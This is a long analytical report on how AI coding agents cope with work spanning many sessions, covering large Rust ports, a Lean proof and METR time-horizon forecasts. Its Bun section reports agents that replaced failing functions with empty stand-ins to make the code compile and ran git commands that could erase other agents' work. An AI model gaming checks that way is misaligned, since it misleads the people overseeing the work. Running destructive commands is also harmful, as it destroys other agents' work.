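The clash fits four of the five rows. Correcting any one of those faults would probably have prevented the bug, so a scheme that allows only one cause would record just one fault in the causal chain.

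A labeller who saw only the last session would probably pick none of them. Suppose a developer opens a new session and complains that pressing Archive deletes messages. If the agent's first repair fails and the developer objects again, Tang and colleagues' scheme would classify the episode as faulty code. The labeller would probably mark the cause "cannot determine", as happened for about half of the faulty-code episodes, because the log would not show how the two pieces of code came to conflict. *CrossSWE*'s category for incompatible interfaces and protocols would describe the conflict correctly but not show that it arose between sessions.

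### How much depends on session boundaries

None of these studies reports what share of failures session boundaries cause. In Tang and colleagues' data, the three causes marked "possibly" cover at most 53% of episodes, so the share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

The lower part of that range is more plausible. Many of the unclear requests were simply vague. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, but the developer apparently wanted buttons for moving between pages. Jin and colleagues' experiment with chains of bugs also suggests a lower figure, since letting agents keep the earlier conversation barely improved their results.

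That estimate applies only to supervised work, where a developer can remind the agent of last week's decision before it goes wrong. Developers also don't complain about conflicts they haven't noticed yet, and the slow structural decay that SlopCodeBench measures may never lead them to complain about any particular session.

Most taxonomies can't measure cross-session incoherence because they classify one run at a time, and a typical benchmark run has no earlier session to contradict. Real projects have earlier sessions, but Tang and colleagues' filter rejected about 1,200 candidate episodes because the claim depended on project facts that the quoted messages did not show. This was a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it may also have removed some conflicts with earlier sessions.

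*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates original mistakes from their knock-on effects. Only 35% of the mistakes that agents made in carrying out actions were original. To extend this method across sessions, researchers would have to find out, for each conflict, which session settled the fact, whether anyone recorded it, and whether the later agent read it. SWE-chat already links conversations to commits and shows which lines the agent wrote, so researchers could try this on repositories with many consecutive sessions.

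## Two Rust rewrites and a Lean proof that held together

Despite such failures, agents finished some very large projects in 2026. In two of them, agents rewrote existing programs in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In a third, they produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike most software projects, all three had an exact standard before the agents started, and a computer could check the agents' work against it.

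### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs their packages and runs their tests. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in freeing memory had caused many crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account is not independent.

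Sumner wanted the Rust version to look like a mechanical translation, with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible. This left the agents with few design decisions, and Sumner had them settle most of the rest before the translation began. A three-hour conversation with Claude produced `PORTING.md`, a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then traced how the program used every field of every data structure and recorded in `LIFETIMES.tsv` how long the memory behind each field had to stay valid. Rust needs this information, but the Zig code didn't state it. Without the table, agents porting different files might make conflicting assumptions about whether a function or its caller frees a piece of memory.

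Two agents reviewed each proposed lifetime, and others looked for contradictions between the two documents. Sumner also read both. The agents then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows and did not see the writer's reasoning. At its peak the project ran 64 agents in four copies of the repository. If each agent had handled only one file, the first draft alone would have taken nearly 5,800 sessions.

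The work went through four stages:

1. The agents drafted every file, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
2. They divided the program into about 100 packages and fixed roughly 16,000 compiler errors.
3. They got the main commands to run, beginning with the one that prints Bun's version number.
4. They fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

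From the second stage on, the list of remaining work came from the compiler and the tests. A new agent could start on the errors for one package without knowing what earlier agents had done.

The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed the tests were really running before merging.

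For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for problems and changed their instructions. Within about two minutes of the full run starting, agents that shared a copy of the code were running git commands that could hide or erase one another's unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents asked to make the code compile replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

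### What broke in Bun

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs that step in every build. The agents used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds, along with everything inside it. The bug appeared only in release builds, which sometimes failed to update a web page after its code changed.

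Another regression is closer to cross-session incoherence. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and the original block size was 2,048. The agents' version used 64, with a comment marking it as a stand-in until "Phase B" supplied the real value. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commits, describes the project's phase B as a stage for checking the translation one layer at a time. But the stand-in remained in the code, and the limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit.

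An agent had noted this unfinished job where no later agent had to look. The code compiled and the tests passed, so the number 64 never appeared on any list of remaining work.

The 19 regressions were those known less than two months after the merge, when Bun's makers still offered the Rust version only as a preview. Since the merge, the team had also completed 11 rounds of security review and started testing Bun's parsers with random input around the clock. The random testing led to about 15 further fixes, though Sumner doesn't say how many of those faults were already in the Zig version. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release.

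Claude Code users have also been running the new code since June, according to Sumner, and Willison found the unreleased version's number in his own copy.

### GitHub's port, one piece at a time

The GitHub Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agents, including those in VS Code. Agents replaced the TypeScript version with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) estimates in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

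| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| How it reached the main code | One merge | 128 pull requests |

GitHub's pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program, averaged over 6,000 lines of new Rust each. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), a bridge between the two languages let the finished Rust parts work with the remaining TypeScript, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout the rewrite. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code that someone has to remember to delete.

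Its advantage is that mismatches show up early. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program the way a user would, ran against each new piece while the rest of the runtime was still the old, working version. This mattered more at GitHub because Toub's colleagues kept adding features to the original during the port, so a design document from the first week could have been out of date by the tenth.

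Toub split large pieces among several agent sessions, each with its own branch and copy of the code. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the part that manages sessions took 15 agent sessions.

GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the port, but other engineers built the connections to GitHub's development kit, helped with builds and reviewed the work, though no person read all 800,000 lines. The $120,000 covers only the models' tokens, not salaries.

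There is less public evidence about the quality of this port than there is for Bun. Downie mentions no defects found after release, but was writing a short commentary and had no particular reason to look for them. The commentary is better evidence for the claims about speed and cost than for any claim that the port was free of defects.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof came as a four-page note and a library of Lean code, without a conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

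Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Each theorem has an exact statement, and a later proof can use the theorem only by meeting every condition in that statement. Here are two very small theorems:

```lean
theorem double_pos (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < 2 * n := by omega

theorem use_it (k : Nat) (hk : 0 < k) : 0 < 2 * k := double_pos k hk
```

The first theorem is that if a whole number $n$ is greater than 0, so is $2n$. The word `omega` calls a tool that finds the proof. The second theorem uses the first, passing it `hk`, the fact that $k$ is greater than 0.

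If an agent in a later session changes the condition in the first theorem to `10 < n`, that theorem is still true, but the second no longer compiles. Lean now requires proof that $k$ is greater than 10, and `hk` shows only that it is greater than 0, so Lean reports an error at that exact place. In the mail program, the compiler accepted the swapped arguments because it checked only that both were whole numbers, whereas a Lean statement can also specify conditions the numbers must satisfy.

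The same rule ensures that the parts of the large proof fit together. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain the whole claim, and one of them proves it by citing theorems from the other 175,185 files. Those theorems cite others, and so on down to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If any theorem in that chain didn't fit the ones it relied on, its file would fail to compile.

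Lean also keeps track of unfinished work. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the gap as an extra assumption behind every theorem that depends on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the assumptions behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. This check would have exposed any stand-in like Bun's 64.

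Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that rechecks every proof, so a fault elsewhere in Lean can't let a false one through. The kernel can also have bugs, and Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models helped uncover a short series of them in 2026. Mathematicians therefore also ran the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis through several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem. All the checkers accepted it, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release.

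People have to judge whether the final statement means what mathematicians intend, because a checker cannot verify this. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, they need to read only twenty-odd lines to do so. The line about the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had already examined it. An agent's mistake in any of the other 17 million lines could waste time but could not make the result false. The proof could still be needlessly long, because Lean accepts any number of separate proofs of the same fact.

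### How Claude's work on the proof was divided

Much more is known about how people checked the proof than about how Claude's sessions produced it. The Lean community certified the result in a statement that doesn't discuss sessions. Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline of the main steps, and the interactive map suggests which files belong to each step. But steps and files don't correspond to sessions, so the map doesn't show how many sessions there were or what each one received from the one before.

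An earlier result gives some idea of how such work can proceed. In August, Claude (2026) published a paper on how many of the function's zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, using a method that could not have proved the hypothesis itself. The published materials describe two Claude Code sessions. All 650 ideas from the first session failed, and the second used about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a task. We can only guess whether the November proof followed the same plan.

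At roughly ten tokens per line, 17 million lines would fill 170 context windows of a million tokens each, so no agent can have had the whole proof in view at once. The parts fit because Lean enforced the statements between them. It is impossible to tell from the finished code whether Claude also kept good notes or repeatedly forgot results and proved them again, though the length would be consistent with a lot of forgetting.

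### A simple model of breaks and checks

A simple model shows why checks matter so much in a long project. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these projects.

Suppose agents build a program over 200 sessions. In each session the agent has to respect 10 shared conventions, such as message codes or the order of a function's arguments, and has a 1% chance of breaking each one. The expected number of breaks is

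$$200 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 20$$

Now add automatic checks that catch 90% of breaks, which the agents then repair. Each of the 2,000 uses of a convention has a 0.1% chance of leaving a lasting break, so the chance that none remain is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.14$$

| Share of breaks that checks catch | Breaks expected to remain | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | About 2 in a billion |
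| 90% | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time is almost certain to leave the program inconsistent unless something checks its work. Raising the share of mistakes that the checks catch from 90% to 99% has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

The percentages in the last column rest on the assumptions that the breaks are independent of one another and equally easy to catch. Neither assumption is likely to be true.

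Breaks tend to come in groups, because sessions share documents and copy existing code. One wrong line in `PORTING.md` could have caused the same fault in hundreds of Bun's files. If the two remaining breaks in the 90% case are an average, and breaks arrive ten at a time, there would be only 0.2 groups on average. The chance of having no breaks would then rise from 14% to about 82%, but the other 18% of projects would each have at least ten.

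Checks also share blind spots. If they catch every break in nine of the conventions and none in the tenth, perhaps the mail program's rule that every database write goes into the log, they still catch 90% overall and leave two breaks on average. A second, equally good set of checks would leave only 0.2 if its misses were independent of the first set's, but two if it had the same blind spot. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, in which different models kept missing the same errors, suggest that shared blind spots are a real danger when agents check one another.

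Bun's process used three different kinds of check. The compiler found mismatched types, and the tests found changed behaviour. The reviewing agents found some faults in code that had compiled, including one where the program would have freed memory while another library was still using it. But none of the three caught the stand-in value of 64.

### What a new product lacks

In a port, agents can consult the old program to answer most of the questions on which sessions might disagree. If an agent porting Bun forgets how a function treats an empty file, it can read the Zig code again. Similarly, the agents on Carlini's compiler could use GCC as a reference, and agents in MirrorCode can run the original programs.

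| | Two ports | Lean proof | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the design comes from | The old program | Alpöge and Claude | People and agents, as they go |
| What exposes a mismatch | Compiler and existing tests | Lean, at every step | Compiler and whatever tests someone writes |
| What can still slip through | Behaviour that no test covers | A statement with the wrong meaning, needless length | Any requirement that nobody wrote down |

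The proof is the exception in the first row, because there was no older version to translate. Claude and Alpöge had to find the argument and choose the intermediate statements, so the proof is better evidence than the ports are that agents can build a very large new structure without contradicting themselves. But its final goal was specified exactly and never changed, whereas customers of a mail program change their minds about what archiving should do.

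All three projects are also known because they succeeded. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other large rewrites that companies announced or finished in 2026, including Shopify's mobile apps and X's website. Such a list leaves out attempts that companies quietly dropped, so it can't show how often these projects succeed.

Some of the missing standards could be added to a new product. If the mail program's server and app took their command codes from one shared Rust type, reusing 7 for a second command would not compile. With separate types for message numbers and days, the swapped arguments would not compile either. The logging rule would need something closer to Lean, such as a theorem that replaying the log always reproduces the database. An agent that added an import that skipped the log could not complete the proof. But someone would first have to think of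 that rule and state it exactly, and until then the faulty import would compile.

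## METR's time horizons and work that spans sessions

Forecasts of AI research rely less on individual successes, such as the ports and the Lean proof, than on a general measure called the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, more than three working days.

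The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they do not measure how long an agent can work alone before it goes off course. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under six hours, quite possibly in one session.

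### From task results to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours instead of five. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it adopted in January 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

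The agent attempts each task in six separate runs, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability $p$ as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

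Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's evaluation that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. As a result, a new model's 80% horizon can go down because it does better on very hard tasks.

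### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR found that the figure had doubled every six to seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030.

METR's suite soon had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. When Kwa wrote in January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. A week later METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger suite helped only briefly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

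Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added harder tasks in November, as they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

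Models did worse where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, found progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the models may simply be behind on this kind of work.

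A coding agent can run a test in seconds, but researchers may need weeks to discover that an evaluation is useless. Bad decisions about a program's architecture can also take a long time to discover, as with the tangled design that HumanLayer eventually abandoned.

The new tasks also make it harder to judge old predictions. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The 27-hour result looks closer to the first guess, but both guesses concerned tasks like those in the older suite.

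### How firm the figures are

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to November's result, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

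ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the doubling time could be wrong.

Small choices in the analysis affect horizon estimates most for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to test those models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

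The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks they analysed took people at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same pattern.

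Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own internal work. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The headline gap of more than a hundredfold is less reliable, because Naam compares these figures with a horizon of 26.7 hours reconstructed from a different index of AI capability. That number is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence.

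Still, 12 minutes is very short, probably in part because real requests are vaguer than METR's tasks and depend on knowledge of the company. Some requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

### What a METR run contains

In each METR run, the harness puts the agent in the task's environment, and the agent works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. The six runs are independent, so the agent can't use anything from an earlier run. METR's account of its method includes no handover between sessions.

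The account doesn't mention compaction either, but some runs probably included it. METR chooses among several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, both of which compact long conversations. METR's *Notes* lists a February 2026 study that measured time horizons with those two. But METR doesn't report separate scores for runs with and without compaction, so we can't tell from its results how much compaction lowers performance.

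METR's tasks require an agent to keep track of its own work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that kept forgetting its failed repairs would do badly, so long horizons are good evidence that agents can stay coherent within a run.

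METR's time horizons are much weaker evidence about later sessions, because METR's tasks are self-contained. METR designs them so that a person with no knowledge of the project can do them from the instructions, and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An experienced engineer on a real project has an advantage over an agent starting a new session, because the engineer remembers last month's decisions. The person in METR's comparison doesn't have that advantage.

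If METR set the whole mail program as a single task, the agent that gave code 7 to "delete" would write the app a few hours later in the same run, and might well still have the code in its context. If the task were only to add archiving to an existing program, METR would have to make sure a newcomer could find out which codes were taken. Neither task would recreate the problem of out-of-date notes.

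Kwa acknowledges that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, but none of METR's tasks included a continuing exchange with a person. It is therefore unclear whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. Horizons also don't convert directly into faster research, which is one reason METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company.

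Automatic scoring doesn't capture everything about the code that later sessions would inherit. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The problems behind those rejections may matter less to agents than to maintainers, since Cuadron and Gupta found that agents could build on their own code almost as well as on human code if their own code had no hidden mistakes.

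### A constant risk of failure

A 50% horizon doesn't directly give the chance of finishing a much longer project. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays:

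$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Only mistakes that ruin the result count in this model, so an agent can still make mistakes and fix them. Better tests would lower the hourly risk of a ruinous mistake and so lengthen $h$, just as they reduced lasting breaks in the earlier model.

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon is

$$27 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 8.7 \text{ hours}$$

A project of 160 hours, or four working weeks, has a success rate of

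$$2^{-160/27} \approx 0.016$$

So an agent that completes half of its 27-hour tasks would finish about one month-long project in 60. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches 160 hours after

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{160}{27}\right) \approx 9.2 \text{ months}$$

The 50% time horizon would reach 160 hours, or one month of work, in August 2027, about three years earlier than the trend METR reported in 2025 implied. Agents would still fail half of the month-long tasks. The 80% horizon would take about six months more to reach 160 hours.

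METR's data don't fit the constant-risk model well. The model always puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts, and METR's fitted curve also falls more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at 160 hours. Every row of the table uses the same 27-hour horizon, and only the assumption about risk changes. In the last row, the risk in each hour grows in proportion to the work already done, so $S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^2}$. This crudely models a project in which every new piece has to agree with a growing number of earlier decisions.

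| Assumption | 80% horizon | Chance of finishing a 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope | 4.9 hours | 19% |
| Constant risk | 8.7 hours | 1.6% |
| Risk that grows with the project | 15 hours | Less than one in a billion |

GPT-5's results look least like the last row, but this doesn't show that growing projects are safe from incoherence. METR's curve averages over many different tasks. If some suit an agent and others don't, most of the long tasks it completes will be ones that suit it, and the average curve will flatten even if the risk of failure rises within each task.

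Repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded in all six runs on about a third of these tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under constant risk, all six runs would have the same result on only 3% to 7% of such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task several times, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% under METR's type of curve.

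The 1.6% is therefore a poor guide to any particular project. An agent may be nearly certain to finish one month-long project and have no chance of finishing another. An exact test oracle seems to help a great deal. Assuming constant risk, Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, would have a 1% chance of completing a task of 80 hours, Epoch AI's low estimate for gotree. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in several languages. METR had published no horizon for either model, but their horizons would have to be far above 12 hours to make those results likely. Cotra likewise thought in March that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

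The figure is also very sensitive to the horizon. Assuming a constant risk of failure, the chance of finishing a 160-hour project rises from less than 0.01% to 17% as the horizon increases from 12 to 62 hours.

The nine-month figure extends a trend to tasks much longer than 27 hours, so it is no more a forecast than the 1.6%. Past data can't show which trend to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's earlier data. All four matched that data about equally well, but their predictions for the future differed greatly.

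### Splitting a month into days

Few people would give an agent a month-long project as a single task and check only the final result. Cotra argues that large software projects may be mostly "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". Teams routinely divide a month's work among several people, even though they can't usefully divide a task as small as debugging one failing test. If most big projects can be divided this way, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and others would do the work, and with good records, none of them would need to understand the whole project.

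Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole project that their task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into tasks that don't require this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

Under constant risk, splitting the work is no help by itself. Take the 160-hour project and divide it into 20 tasks of eight hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes each one 81% of the time, and the chance that all 20 succeed is still 1.6%. The benefit comes from checking each piece before the next one starts. If a perfect check catches every failure and the agent gets one fresh attempt, the chance of finishing becomes

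$$\left(1 - 0.186^2\right)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

That calculation is too optimistic. It treats the second attempt as independent of the first, but METR's repeated runs often fail on the same tasks. It also assumes that 20 correct pieces make a correct whole, which was not true of the mail program's server and app.

Researchers could use METR's tasks to test directly how much splitting work across sessions lowers an agent's success rate. They could stop an agent every few hours, give the files and notes to a new session, and compare the success rate with that of agents that worked straight through.

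## What session limits mean for forecasts of automated AI research

METR's time horizons don't include handovers between sessions, so forecasters who use them have to decide how much extra time to allow for large codebases and lost context. The April 2025 scenario AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, allowed a separate number of months for each remaining obstacle. By November 2026 its forecasters were mostly extrapolating from the overall speed of progress at Anthropic instead.

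### Three months for large codebases

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. The company could run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

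One of their methods extended METR's trend. Lifland put more weight on another, called "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters started from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and predicted when agents would match roughly the best score a person could reach in eight hours. They then listed the ways real work is harder, ordered them so that each milestone included all the earlier ones, and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

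| What agents must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
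| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough because the ranges are wide and lopsided. Lifland's 80% range for large codebases ran from two weeks to 18 months. The calendar time would also be shorter than the table's figures, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research along the way.

The codebase step goes from changing 10,000 lines in files totalling 20,000 lines to changing over 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000. Lifland judged that the number of changed lines mattered more than the size of the files, and treated the whole step as a fourfold increase in difficulty, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months per doubling. He then halved that estimate because he reasoned that agents would master larger codebases faster if nothing else about the tasks got harder. FutureSearch objected that there were few data points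 and that an agent might have to understand a million lines to make the necessary changes.

Large codebases accounted for 7% to 15% of the total, and memory had no row of its own. FutureSearch mentioned memory under vague goals, where agents would need it to handle the changing preferences of dozens of people. The rows for codebases, vague goals and interacting projects add up to about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for FutureSearch. These sums are generous upper estimates of the time the forecasters allowed for problems like cross-session incoherence.

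Bun's port suggests that the small allowance for size was reasonable. In May 2026 agents translated more than 500,000 lines in 11 days, well before METR measured a month-long time horizon for any model. But the milestone requires 80% reliability on many kinds of projects, and Bun was one project with excellent tests and an engineer who corrected the agents. HumanLayer's abandoned codebase was less than a tenth the size of Bun's, which fits the forecasters' view that missing feedback would be at least as big an obstacle as size.

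Estimates of the gaps are also much harder to check than the starting point. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. Nobody has a similar record of predicting how long it takes to get from a benchmark to real work.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected a much longer wait. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, learn from their own failures and improve with practice. A model begins each session no better at the job than it was in the last.

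Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong, which would teach nobody to play. He had also seen Claude Code undo an optimization they had worked out together, because compaction had dropped the reason for it. He thought summaries might work in software, where most of the work is already text, but would be brittle elsewhere. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he expected companies to release early forms of such learning within a year, but thought reaching human level could take another five to ten years.

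AI research is more like software engineering than like learning the saxophone, because its code, logs and results are all text that a later session can read. Jin and colleagues' results on chains of bugs are also slight evidence against Patel, since agents that kept their earlier conversation did hardly any better than agents that started afresh. But those chains were only three bugs long, and Patel was writing about skill that takes months to build. A researcher's sense of which results to distrust may be hard to capture in notes.

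### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If lost context severely limited agents' usefulness in research, a company that relies heavily on them should show little acceleration. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The underlying finding, from METR's assessment of the company, covers only how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks.

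METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing about the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

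| Measure | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
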